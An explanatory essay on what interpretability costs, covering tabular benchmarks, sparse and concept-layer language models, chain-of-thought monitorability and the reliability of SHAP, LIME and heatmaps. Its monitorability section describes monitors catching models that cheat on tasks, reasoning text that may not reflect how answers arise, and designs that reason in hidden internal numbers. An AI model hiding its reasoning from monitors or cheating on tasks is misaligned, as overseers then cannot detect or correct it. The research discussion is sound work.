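*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) is a public benchmark that ranks readable models and black boxes together. Its organisers examined 1,053 datasets by hand, kept 51, and ran 16 kinds of model on them. They rate models with the Elo system from chess, treating each dataset as a match between two models where the lower error wins. EBM had a fair chance, because its own developers supplied the range of settings to search and the organisers accidentally let some of its training runs exceed the time limit.

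Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning* reproduces the ratings of 10 June 2026. TabPFN-3, the top single model, had 1673 points; LightGBM, a popular version of boosted trees, had 1433; EBM had 1272; and linear models had 962. The expected win rate of the higher-rated model is 1/(1+10^(−gap/400)), where the gap is the difference in points. LightGBM, 161 points ahead of EBM, should therefore beat it on about 72% of datasets, and TabPFN-3, 401 points ahead, should beat it on about 91%. EBM should beat a linear model on about 86%.

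Codesota calls the gap of about 160 points the price of full interpretability. But a win rate is a poor measure of how much accuracy is lost, because a model that is only slightly more accurate on every dataset would win all its matches.

The gap also depends on how much effort goes into tuning the black box. On the 2025 board, LightGBM and EBM were almost level with default settings, at 1206 and 1202 points. After the organisers tried 200 more settings for each model and combined the best versions, LightGBM rose to 1532 and EBM only to 1292. A team with no time for such a search may lose little accuracy by choosing EBM. A combined EBM may also be harder to read than a single one, because averaging the probabilities from several additive models doesn't generally produce another additive model.

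### The size of the loss

Erickson and colleagues publish scores for every dataset, which show how much accuracy a team would lose by choosing an interpretable model. For yes-or-no outcomes, the score is AUC, where higher is better. For numerical outcomes, it is the root mean squared error (RMSE), a measure of typical error that gives extra weight to large mistakes, where lower is better. The scores below are for the tuned and combined version of each model.

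| What the model predicts (dataset) | Score | Linear model | EBM | LightGBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trouble repaying debts (GiveMeSomeCredit) | AUC | 0.841 | 0.865 | 0.867 |
| Risk on home-equity credit (heloc) | AUC | 0.786 | 0.799 | 0.799 |
| Onset of diabetes (diabetes) | AUC | 0.831 | 0.840 | 0.837 |
| Whether a driver accepts a coupon (in_vehicle_coupon_recommendation) | AUC | 0.735 | 0.807 | 0.845 |
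| Medical insurance costs (healthcare_insurance_expenses) | RMSE | 6,085 | 4,499 | 4,512 |
| Price of a diamond (diamonds) | RMSE | 1,144 | 612 | 519 |
| Price of a house (miami_housing) | RMSE | 17,554 | 9,823 | 7,961 |
| Noise from an aircraft wing section (airfoil_self_noise) | RMSE | 4.74 | 1.94 | 1.45 |

The difference on GiveMeSomeCredit means that LightGBM would rank two more pairs correctly than EBM out of 1,000 random pairs of one borrower who got into financial trouble and one who didn't. A very large lender might still care about that. On the diabetes data, EBM's lead of 0.003 is much smaller than the variation between test splits, so the two models are best treated as tied.

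The losses on numerical targets can be much larger. EBM's error was 18% higher than LightGBM's for diamonds, 23% higher for Miami houses and 33% higher for wing noise. On these datasets, EBM still closed more than 80% of the gap in error between a linear model and LightGBM. Much of the accuracy that teams fear losing with a readable model is therefore lost by fitting straight lines, and they can avoid most of that loss with a model they can still read.

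These results fit the idea of the Rashomon set. Debt problems and disease depend on many things that the tables don't record, so many models reach about the same score. A few physical quantities, acting together, largely determine the noise of a wing section in a wind tunnel, so a simple model is less likely to match a complex one. The pattern has exceptions, such as insurance costs, where EBM did slightly better than LightGBM, and coupons, where it did clearly worse.

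The Amazon_employee_access dataset, which concerns requests for access to company resources, illustrates Rudin's condition that inputs should be meaningful. Its columns are mostly identification codes. EBM reached an AUC of 0.842 on it, below even the linear model's 0.851, and the best black box reached 0.883.

Erickson and colleagues also found that, averaged over all datasets, the best method on each had an error 14.4% lower than EBM's and 8.3% lower than LightGBM's. For yes-or-no tasks, error is one minus the AUC, so the percentage difference in error can look larger than the difference in AUC. EBM took about three times as long as LightGBM to train but made predictions about 13 times as fast, and prediction speed may matter more to a bank that scores applicants all day.

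All these comparisons use datasets as supplied. Erickson and colleagues say that reworking the inputs could improve the scores and change the ranking. Rudin credits this kind of work for her best results, so TabArena does not test her claim that readable models become more accurate over repeated rounds of analysis. The original benchmark also used only data for which a random split into training and test cases made sense. Such a split may not suit a lender's data, because its future customers may differ from its past ones. TabArena's maintainers have since extended the project to data that should not be split at random.

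A team can measure on its own data how much accuracy an interpretable model loses. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* recommends starting with a linear model or a decision tree, then trying additive models before more complex ones, which shows how much accuracy each increase in complexity gains. A bank that followed this advice on the GiveMeSomeCredit dataset would probably stop at the additive model, while a house-price website might go on to a more complex one.

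### The new black boxes

TabPFN-3 is a tabular foundation model, a neural network that its developers trained in advance on many other tables. It takes a team's past cases and a new case as input and predicts the answer for the new case in one pass, without training on the team's data. There is no formula specific to the task for anyone to inspect.

Such models have raised the accuracy that readable models must match. An older version, TabPFNv2, already appears in the 2025 results. It scored 0.801 on home-equity credit against EBM's 0.799, and the two were level on diabetes. But on wing noise its error was 1.07, and EBM's was 80% higher. On the yes-or-no task of predicting whether Polish companies would go bankrupt, TabPFNv2 scored 0.981, EBM 0.964 and LightGBM 0.957. A team that compares EBM only with boosted trees could conclude that a readable model loses no accuracy on the bankruptcy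 task, and miss the considerable gain from TabPFNv2.

The top of the June ratings is already out of date. In October 2026, Kalelioğlu's *Tabular Models Benchmark* ranked two newer models, TabPFN-3.5 and LimiX-2, well above TabPFN-3 on 19 datasets. It included no EBM and used a different rating scale, so its results can't be used to update the 401-point gap. It also ranked logistic regression slightly above XGBoost, another popular version of boosted trees, which is a good reason not to rely on any single ranking.

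Developers may be able to make the new models easier to inspect instead of replacing them. A method called KernelICL, published in 2026, does this with little loss of accuracy by making each prediction a weighted average of the outcomes of past cases. A doctor could then see which patients counted most towards a prediction, but not why the model treated them as similar, because the network that sets the weights remains opaque.

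### Whether people understand the readable model

The benchmarks are based on the assumption that people understand an interpretable model better than a black box. Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues tested this in *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), using two problems from public policy. They asked people to predict a model's output, identify its most important input, and say how well they felt they understood the model. The interpretable models had no consistent advantage. Bell and colleagues suggest that these models may be harder to understand than researchers think, and that extra information about a model can confuse people.

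Two policy problems are too few to settle the question for every kind of model or user, and people can learn to read a curve with practice. But the result weakens both sides of the dispute, because a team that accepts a larger error to make its model readable may gain nothing if its users can't follow it. Billa and colleagues counted coefficients and branches instead of testing readers, so their method can show that one tree is smaller than another but not whether a loan officer can use either.

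## What does it cost to make a language model understandable?

An additive model gives each column of a table its own curve, which works because a column means the same thing in every row. A word's meaning, however, can change with the words around it. Suppose a hospital replaced the asthma column in its pneumonia records with the doctors' notes. A model that added points for each word would give "no history of asthma" the same points as "history of asthma", plus the points for "no". Adding a term for the pair "no" and "asthma" would fix that case but fail on "no fever, but a history of asthma", which contains the same pair. The model has to use the rest of the sentence to determine which words belong together.

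There are also far too many combinations of tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes. A typical vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, which makes about ten billion ordered pairs, even before counting each token's position in the text. The model also has to score every token in the vocabulary each time it chooses the next token of its answer.

A developer who wants an understandable language model therefore has to simplify something other than the list of inputs. OpenAI has tried removing most of a network's connections so that people can trace the rest. The company Guide Labs has built a model that adds up concepts instead of words. It takes less work to leave the network unchanged and read the text it writes while it reasons.

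### Networks with few connections

In an ordinary, or dense, neural network, each neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code at OpenAI, removing nearly all of these connections. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the others to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, and in the sparsest models only about one weight in 1,000 was not zero.

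To test whether this helped, they wrote 20 small coding tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task they searched for a circuit, the smallest set of parts that could do the task while every other part was held at its average value. The circuit had to perform about as well as a model that gives the right answer a probability of 86%. Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than circuits in a dense model that predicted code equally well. When the researchers disabled only the circuit, the network's performance on the task collapsed.

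The simplest circuit decides how to close a piece of quoted text. In Python, text that opens with a single quotation mark must close with one, and the same goes for double marks. The circuit works as follows:

1. An early layer turns the opening mark into two numbers. One is positive for either kind of mark, so it detects quotation marks. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it records the type.
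2. Several layers later, an attention head, a component that copies information from earlier in the text, uses the detector to find the opening mark and skip the words in between.
3. The head copies the type to the current position. A positive number raises the score of the double mark, and a negative number raises the score of the single mark.

The circuit uses nine connections. Its four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so they probably have other functions too. Gao and colleagues found that only some parts of the circuit keep the same meaning across all the training text.

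They also used a circuit to predict a mistake. One model calculates how many brackets should close a list by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the text so far. The researchers reasoned that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. The correct prediction is good evidence that the researchers understood the calculation and hadn't just found an explanation that fit it.

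Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. A training run that takes a week for a dense model would take between two and 19 years on the same machines. Interpreting the models also takes people's time. The researchers spent about a day on each of the three circuits they interpreted by hand, and these were among the simplest.

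Much of the extra computing comes from the hardware. The chips that run language models get most of their speed from units that multiply solid blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100, these units can do about 989 trillion operations a second, against about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. When the non-zero weights are scattered, nearly all the multiplications in the fast units are by zero. A chip designed for sparse networks would need extra wiring to carry each weight to the right place, so it still could not match a chip designed for dense ones. The researchers expect to remove some of the waste, such as neurons that never activate, but conclude that nobody will be able to train a frontier model this way.

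At a fixed size, removing more weights from a sparse model makes its circuits smaller and easier to read, but its predictions get worse. Making the network larger improves both, but Gao and colleagues have had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, far fewer than the many billions in large language models.

OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) suggests two ways to address the inefficiency of sparse models, which are finding more efficient training methods and extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models. For the second, the researchers trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with a translator between them at each layer. When they changed the number for quotation type in the sparse model and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. This approach would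 let a company keep its efficient dense model, but the sparse model would then be a post-hoc explanation, and someone would have to check that it was faithful.

### A layer of named concepts

Guide Labs' language model, Steerling-8B, has about 8 billion weights. Most of it is an ordinary transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all language models. At each position in the text, a transformer produces a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, and uses it to score every token that could go there. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a technical report from June 2026, describes an extra layer between the hidden state and the scores. It splits the hidden state into labelled concepts, unlabelled concepts that the model discovered in training, and a remainder. The score of token y is then

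score(y) = Σ kᵢ(Kᵢ·W_y) + Σ uⱼ(Uⱼ·W_y) + ε·W_y

Here kᵢ is how active labelled concept i is, from 0 to 1, and Kᵢ·W_y is the number of points the concept gives token y when fully active. The second sum does the same for the unlabelled concepts, and the last term is the remainder's contribution.

People can read this the way they read an additive credit model. In an invented example, the model is choosing the next word after "put all my savings into one", and "stock" has a score of 3.2. The concept "investing" contributed 1.8 points, "risk" 0.4, the unlabelled concepts 0.7 and the remainder 0.3. Without "investing", the score would fall to 1.4, and "stock" would be about six times less likely relative to a word that the concept doesn't affect.

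Guide Labs had to create the labels first. A language model tagged 44 million passages, and the company grouped the tags into 33,732 concepts. It then trained a smaller model to label the full training set of about 11 billion passages. Steerling-8B also has 101,196 unlabelled concepts, but it uses at most 160 concepts of both kinds for any one token.

The split is exact because the remainder is defined as whatever the concepts leave over, so the parts would add up to the right total even if the concepts were meaningless. A more useful figure is the share of the scores that comes from concepts, which Guide Labs puts at 87.6%. That share includes the unlabelled concepts, which outnumber the labelled ones three to one.

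The split also covers only the last step. It shows that "investing" raised the score of "stock", but not how 32 transformer layers detected that the text was about investing. Guide Labs says it does not claim the entire model is understandable, and only the end of Steerling-8B would count as interpretable.

### What the concept layer costs

The layer accounts for about 4% of Steerling-8B's weights, and Guide Labs expects it to take up less than 1% of a frontier model. Worse predictions would matter more. A language model's prediction error normally falls along a regular curve as its developer spends more on training. Guide Labs trained small models with and without the layer to see how it changes this curve, and concluded that it causes "a small, fixed scaling offset" rather than a penalty that grows with size.

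This is encouraging, but it depends on a long extrapolation. Among the small models with a concept layer, the largest used about 30 times as much computing as the smallest, and Steerling-8B used about 250 times as much as that largest small model. In the smallest models, the concept layer can also be bigger than the rest of the network, so their results are hard to generalise from. Guide Labs' curve predicted an error of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, slightly better than the actual 2.72.

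Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven standard tests. Six other open models of similar size, which were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing, averaged 57.8%. Guide Labs describes this as a gap of about 10%. The six models' scores varied widely. Steerling-8B beat two older ones, LLaMA2 7B (48.2%) and DeepSeek 7B (49.3%), but was well behind OLMo 2 7B (67.3%). On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it scored 46.4%, while the four stronger models scored between 63% and 66%.

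It is hard to say how much of this gap comes from the concept layer, because the other models had more training and differ from Steerling-8B in their data and design. Guide Labs also reports mistakes that had little to do with concepts, such as hiding too much of the text from the model late in training and including too little mathematics and code. Comparing Steerling-8B with a model of the same size, trained on the same data without the layer, would show the layer's effect much better than comparing it with other companies' models.

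One experiment does isolate the loss in performance. Guide Labs trained a smaller model without the remainder, so every score had to come from concepts. Its accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, was about 0.31, against 0.36 for the same model with a remainder. Guessing would give 0.25, so the model lost almost half of its gain over guessing. Guide Labs kept the remainder, so it also chose performance over complete readability when the loss became large.

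Guide Labs' February 2026 release announcement, *Steerling-8B*, reports that removing the remainder from the finished model has only a small effect on several tests. Both results can be true, because the remainder may matter a lot while the model is learning and much less afterwards.

### Whether the concepts are real

In a forum post also titled *Steerling-8B*, a reader of the announcement objected that training the layer to match labels could make the model look interpretable without the named concepts having any effect on its decisions.

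The scores are calculated from the concepts, so anyone who changes a concept in this layer can work out beforehand how much the scores will change. The objection as stated therefore doesn't fit this design, but a related one is harder to answer. A concept labelled "sports" might also carry information about gender, and the model could then use gender while its explanation listed only sports. Guide Labs discusses this example and calls the problem concept leakage.

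The company tries to prevent leakage during training. For much of the main run, it replaced the model's own estimates of the labelled concepts with the correct labels at least half the time, which left less room for the estimates to carry other information. It also penalised overlap between labelled and unlabelled concepts. To check the result, it had another language model rate how well the tokens that each concept promotes most matched the concept's label. The average rating was 3.77 out of 5. Training did not directly reward this match, so the rating is evidence that the labels are meaningful, but a concept could score well and still carry hidden information.

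A test called steering gave a more mixed result. Guide Labs pushed the model towards a chosen concept and checked whether the text changed to fit. Late in the main training run, about a third of the concepts tested never became active, however hard the company pushed. Guide Labs then added training that rewarded the model for responding, and the average score for expressing the concept rose from 1.07 to 1.25 out of 2. This shows that developers can train a model to respond to its labels, but it is weaker evidence that the model already used those concepts as labelled.

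### Reasoning written in words

Many recent language models work through a problem in writing before answering, producing a chain of thought. This makes them better at hard problems, so developers did not have to sacrifice performance to get readable reasoning. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, standard designs cannot reason through many steps without a chain of thought (*Chain of Thought Monitorability*, issue brief, 2026). The text may not report what actually produced the answer, however. The main drawback of readable reasoning is that developers give up other things to keep it, such as shorter answers or a more efficient design.

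OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) calls part of this cost a "monitorability tax". A model is monitorable if a monitor, usually another language model, can predict things about its behaviour, such as whether it cheated on a task. OpenAI measured this with 13 evaluations across 24 test environments. In almost all of them, a monitor that read the chain of thought did much better than one that saw only actions and answers.

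The researchers then trained a series of models of different sizes. The largest used about 100 times as much computing in initial training as the smallest. They ran each model at several levels of reasoning effort and compared models that did equally well on tests of science, mathematics and programming. A small model that reasoned at length could often match a large model that reasoned briefly, and the small model was easier to monitor. This makes sense because a larger network does more computation internally for each token it writes, while a smaller one has to write out more of its reasoning.

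The computing needed for an answer is roughly proportional to the model's size times the number of tokens it writes. An invented example shows how a smaller model can need more computing. Suppose a model with 30 billion weights solves a problem in 1,000 tokens and a model with 10 billion weights needs 6,000. The smaller model uses a third as much computing per token but writes six times as many tokens, so its answer takes twice as much computing.

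A company could instead spend the extra money on letting the large model reason for longer, which would usually give better answers than the small model's. For a company willing to spend that much anyway, the tax is the difference in quality between the two models' answers, which OpenAI found to be small in its tests. The size of the tax therefore depends on which models a company compares and what it would otherwise do with the money.

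OpenAI trained each model only once, and one of the middle-sized models did not fit the trend. The tests covered only subjects close to those in the models' training. The comparison also left out waiting time, which matters to users because a model must write a long chain of thought before it answers.

A cheaper way to learn more about a model's reasoning is to ask it follow-up questions. OpenAI tried this, asking, for example, whether the model had used a particular hint. Reading the model's reasoning about these questions helped monitors more than seeing only its replies. A company could ask follow-up questions only in suspicious cases instead of paying for extra reasoning every time.

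### Shorter reasoning is harder to follow

Every token costs money, so developers have a reason to shorten chains of thought. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, measured how this affects readability. They trained GPT-OSS-120B, a model whose weights OpenAI has published, to reach correct answers with less reasoning. Another language model then rated the chains from 0 to 4 for whether they included all the reasoning needed and whether a person could understand them. On hard science questions, the combined score fell from 3.79 to 3.48.

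The researchers then retrained the shortened model to make its reasoning more informative. For each question, the model wrote several chains of reasoning, each with an answer. It received a higher reward when an answer was much more likely after the chain that led to it than after the other chains, which favours reasoning that indicates the answer. On the science questions, retraining recovered 56% of the lost readability and kept 80% of the reduction in tokens. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24% of the readability and kept about 73% of the reduction.

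A company can therefore recover some readability without returning to full-length reasoning, at least in this model. The original loss of readability was also fairly small. But the judge rated only how complete and clear the text seemed, and a reasoning chain can seem complete and clear without accurately reflecting how the model reached its answer.

### What laboratories have promised

OpenAI stated in December 2025 that it would use its evaluations to inform future decisions about models and data. It also wrote that accepting the monitorability tax "may become necessary" as models improve and people use them where more is at stake, but it did not commit to doing so. The company also reported that monitorability did not get much worse in two of its largest training runs for teaching models to reason, though it warned that much larger runs might have a different effect.

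In January 2026, the Frontier Model Forum recommended that developers publish tests of monitorability and report the results for their own models. It also advised against training models to make their chains of thought look nice, and in favor of designs that require models to reason in words. A company following this advice might turn down a change that made its model slightly more capable but its reasoning much harder to read. The recommendations are voluntary, though. Two of them begin with "all else equal", and the Forum adds that other considerations may override them.

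The Forum does not recommend publishing the chains themselves, because it worries that companies would then tidy them up for the public. This concern is reasonable, but without the chains, outsiders mostly have to rely on scores and summaries. The developer's staff may be able to read a model's reasoning when the bank that deploys the model and the customer whose application it assesses cannot.

The larger threat to readable reasoning is a model designed to pass its internal numbers from one step of reasoning to the next, or from one copy of itself to another, without first turning them into text. In September 2026, *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, said companies were beginning to explore such designs. It does not name the companies or say how far they have got.

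Redwood Research asks AI companies to report a measure from Google DeepMind called opaque serial depth, which is roughly how many steps of calculation a model can do in sequence without writing anything readable. Outside evaluators would verify the figures. The reports would include unreleased models at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, because a company could otherwise develop a new design for a long time before outsiders knew about it. Redwood Research also wants each company to publish how it weighs performance against monitorability, and roughly how much of its research goes into designs that reason without words. Without this information, outsiders can't tell whether a company is giving up anything to keep its models' reasoning readable.

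### Who pays

OpenAI pays for sparse models out of its research budget. A company that sold one would pay for the extra computing with every answer, so companies are unlikely to offer them to customers. The research produces knowledge about how networks calculate, which other researchers can use because OpenAI released the models.

Most of the cost of Guide Labs' concept layer comes before anyone uses the model, when the company builds the labels and trains the model with them. Customers then get a partial explanation of each answer, along with any loss of quality the layer causes.

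Readable reasoning costs money every time a model answers. The developer pays if the customer has a flat subscription, the customer pays if the bill depends on the number of tokens, and the user waits longer in both cases. A developer that keeps its models' reasoning readable may also lose business to competitors that switch to a cheaper hidden kind, which makes a voluntary norm of readability hard to sustain. Much of the benefit goes to people outside the transaction, who are safer if the developer catches a model misbehaving.

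A bank that wants to use a language model on loan applications has little control over this tradeoff. It could choose a model like Steerling-8B and accept weaker performance in exchange for seeing the last step of the model's computation. If it chooses a stronger model, the supplier decides how much reasoning the model writes and whether the bank may read it.

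## Can an explanation added to a finished model be believed?

Many teams keep a black-box model and add a post-hoc explanation to each prediction. The standard tools give real information about the model, and developers have used them to find serious faults in models. But the tools can give different reasons for the same prediction, and an explanation that looks sensible is only weak evidence that the prediction is right.

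### How LIME and SHAP work

LIME explains one prediction of a black-box model by testing how the model behaves on similar inputs. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) tried it on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts by whether they were about Christianity or atheism. To explain the result for one post, LIME makes thousands of copies with random words deleted and runs the classifier on each. It then fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs, using only a handful of words so that people can read it, and gives the weights of those words as the explanation.

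Copies that resemble the original post get more weight. A copy at distance D from the post has weight exp(−D²/σ²), where the developer chooses σ. With a small σ, the linear model describes only the closest copies, and a larger σ makes it describe more of them. Two developers who choose different values of σ can therefore get different explanations of the same prediction.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge two limits. LIME's linear model fits badly if the black box behaves erratically even among close copies of the input. The pieces LIME removes may also be unable to express the real reason for a prediction. For images, LIME hides patches, so it can't explain a classifier that labels every sepia-toned photo "retro", because the tint is in every patch. LIME can measure how well its linear model fits the copies, and Ribeiro and colleagues suggest showing users that figure.

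SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, starts from the model's average output for a reference group. It divides the difference between that average and the prediction among the inputs, as if they were players joining a team one at a time. Each input gets the change in output when it joins, averaged over every possible order of joining:

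φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here φᵢ is the share of input i, n is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of the other inputs. In the usual implementations, v(S) is the model's average output when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest have values from the reference group. The fraction is the proportion of joining orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

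Suppose a model with two inputs, income and debt, puts an applicant's risk of default at 0.45. The table shows the calculation for two reference groups.

| Reference group | No inputs known | Income alone | Debt alone | Both | Income's share | Debt's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.025 | 0.225 |

With group A, income contributes 0.10 if it is added first (from 0.10 to 0.20) and 0.20 if it is added after debt (from 0.25 to 0.45), so its share is the average, 0.15. Debt contributes 0.15 if it is added first and 0.25 if it is added after income, so its share is 0.20. The shares add up to 0.35, the full difference between 0.10 and 0.45.

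Group B might be mostly people with incomes about as low as the applicant's. Income now adds nothing if it joins first and 0.05 if it joins second, so its share falls to 0.025, and debt gets 0.225. The model and the applicant are the same, but income accounts for 43% of the difference in one explanation and 10% in the other.

Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only way of dividing a prediction among its inputs that meets three conditions. The shares must add up to the prediction, a missing input must get nothing, and an input's share must not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes more. The proof doesn't determine which explanation to give the applicant, because it applies only once someone has chosen v, and each reference group has its own v.

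Both explanations can be correct because they answer different questions. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) recommends choosing the reference group to fit the question. An applicant who wants to know why the bank refused her but accepted others needs a comparison with people it accepted. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that tables of data rarely have a neutral reference point, and that the choice between zero, the mean and the median can fundamentally change the explanation. A list of SHAP values is hard to interpret unless the developer states which reference group was used.

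### Different reasons for the same prediction

SHAP can also give different answers each time it runs with the same settings, because the usual implementations rely on sampling. For a model with n inputs, an exact calculation needs 2ⁿ⁻¹ sets of inputs for each input, or 524,288 sets when n is 20, so the implementations sample instead and often draw only about 100 people from the reference group.

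Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, reran SHAP on the same models and cases. In one example, a neural network refused a loan with high confidence. The first run listed the loan's size, the applicant's existing credit lines and the loan's duration as the top reasons. The second run listed savings, checking account status and credit history instead.

That example, from the German Credit dataset, is extreme. The leading input there kept first place in about 96% of runs for the same type of network. On GiveMeSomeCredit, a much larger set of borrowers, the leading input differed in 43% of comparisons between runs. The SHAP values moved very little, but several inputs had shares of nearly the same size, so small changes reordered them. The reordering matters to anyone who receives only a list of the top reasons. An additive model, which is almost as accurate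 as boosted trees on this data, avoids the problem because its curves give the same contributions every time someone reads them.

A developer can stabilise SHAP by replacing the sampled people with a few summary points. Hwang and colleagues found that this made results consistent across runs, but the top reasons often differed from those SHAP gave with the full training data. They recommend running SHAP several times and reporting how much the results vary. This can take days, since one run on 9,000 borrowers took about 24 hours on a single high-end graphics chip.

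Different explanation methods also disagree with each other. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists who used explanation tools at work. Twenty-two of them almost always ran more than one method on a prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one explanation and towards granting it in another.

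Krishna and colleagues compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on the same predictions. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders. Disagreement was worse for text, where most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top words in the same position. For images, LIME and SHAP agreed closely about which patches mattered, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Two methods that score single pixels had a correlation of only 0.001.

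These conflicts don't always mean a method is wrong. LIME reports the slopes of a fitted line and SHAP reports shares of a difference, so the two would often differ even if both worked perfectly. But few people who read a list of reasons know which quantity it shows.

### Whether explanations track the model

Cynthia Rudin argues that an added explanation can never be completely faithful, because anyone who had a perfectly faithful one could use it in place of the original model. She adds that if an explanation agrees with the original model 90% of the time, a reader can't tell whether a given case is in the other 10%. The first argument works well against a simple model offered as a copy of the original. It has less force against SHAP, which doesn't try to copy the model. A SHAP value can be an exact answer to a narrow question and still reveal little about how the model calculates. Rudin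 proposes calling such results "summaries of predictions", which seems more accurate than "explanations".

Tests show that these summaries do depend on the model. Ribeiro and colleagues ran LIME on models that used at most ten words for any prediction, so they knew which words mattered, and LIME found more than 90% of them. This is good evidence that LIME works on simple models, but a black box is harder to summarise. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) scored how well explanations ranked the inputs that mattered to a model, with random explanations scoring about zero. On Californian house prices, SHAP scored 0.63 and LIME 0.71. Both scored only about 0.3 on wine quality, where 11 chemical measurements overlap, so a team can't assume that a tool that worked on one dataset will work as well on another.

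Methods that highlight parts of an image have a worse record. According to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), early tests found that some of these heatmaps barely changed when researchers altered the model's weights. In another test, researchers removed the features that a heatmap rated most important, retrained the model and measured the drop in accuracy. Several methods did little better than a random ranking. Later work found that such tests are flawed because replacing part of an image with a fixed value makes the image unnatural, and the model may react to that rather than to the missing information.

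Measures of faithfulness also conflict. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* reports that two of them can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. A vendor that advertises a "faithful" explanation therefore has to say which test the explanation passed. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a checklist for researchers, calls for at least one check with scrambled weights or labels, one measure of faithfulness and one of stability. Developers can also make explanations misleading on purpose.

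### Heatmaps on medical images

Heatmaps are common in medical imaging, where researchers can compare them with regions that doctors have marked. *Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology* (da Silva, 2026) makes this comparison for breast cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes. GradCAM++, which uses a network's internal signals to find the areas that raised its score, came closest to the pathologists' markings. SHAP was the most faithful, meaning that hiding the pixels it rated highest lowered the network's confidence the most. A hospital that chose the method that best matched pathologists' markings would therefore not get the most faithful one, although the gap between the two was small. The comparison with pathologists included only images that the networks had classified correctly, so it can't show what a heatmap looks like when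 the network is wrong.

That question matters more in practice, because hospitals show heatmaps so that doctors can notice when a network has relied on the wrong part of an image. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested this in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* They trained two networks on chest X-rays from one American hospital, then ran them on X-rays from that hospital, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the networks flagged were false alarms, so a warning could have helped doctors.

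The heatmaps came from Grad-CAM, an older version of GradCAM++, and they passed the check with scrambled weights. But on the Stanford images, the hottest point was inside the radiologist-marked region only 57.5% of the time for one network and 38.1% for the other. Radiologists who marked a single point hit the region 88.8% of the time. A miss doesn't prove the heatmap was unfaithful, since the network may have relied on the wrong area.

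Chapagai and colleagues then measured how strongly each heatmap concentrated on the chest and tested whether this separated correct flags from false alarms. For the first network at its home hospital, it did no better than guessing (an AUC of 0.48), while the network's confidence reached 0.65. In Hanoi, the heatmap score did better than guessing (0.62) but worse than confidence (0.69). Adding the heatmap score to confidence never raised the AUC by more than about 0.01, and it lowered the first network's AUC in Hanoi. Errors were slightly more likely with more concentrated maps at the home hospital but less likely with them in Hanoi, so a rule learned in one place was wrong in the other.

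In Hanoi, 57% of the first network's flags were false alarms. Keeping only the half it was most confident about reduced this to 42%, and keeping the half whose heatmaps were most concentrated on the chest reduced it to 50%. This second measure is crude, and a radiologist who looks at the whole heatmap might notice more. But these results give hospitals little reason to treat a sensible heatmap as a sign that a finding is correct.

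Explanations do worse on newer systems that answer questions about an image in words. In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) studied heatmaps of "attention", the weight that a model gives to each part of the image as it answers. They hid small patches of a chest X-ray one at a time and recorded how much the answer shifted. For three versions of MedGemma, a small medical model, patches with more attention tended to affect the answer slightly less (correlations between −0.05 and −0.17). On a second set of X-rays, the correlation was close to zero. Another model, LLaVA-RAD, had a positive correlation, but it gave the same answer without the image 99% of the time.

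Hiding one patch at a time can miss a finding that spreads over many patches, because the rest of the finding stays in the image. The test is still informative because Sadanandan and Behzadan ran related checks on two ordinary X-ray classifiers, and those heatmaps matched the radiologists' markings better than chance. So the failure seems to lie in the attention maps being tested rather than in the images or the markings.

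### Language models that explain themselves

A language model can put another tool's results into words, as one AI vendor does with SHAP values. If the values are 0.225 for debt and 0.025 for income, the model might write that the bank refused the loan "because of high debt and low income". That sentence omits the reference group and the fact that debt counted nine times as much as income. A person or a program can at least check it against the SHAP values, but there are no such values to check when a model explains its own decision.

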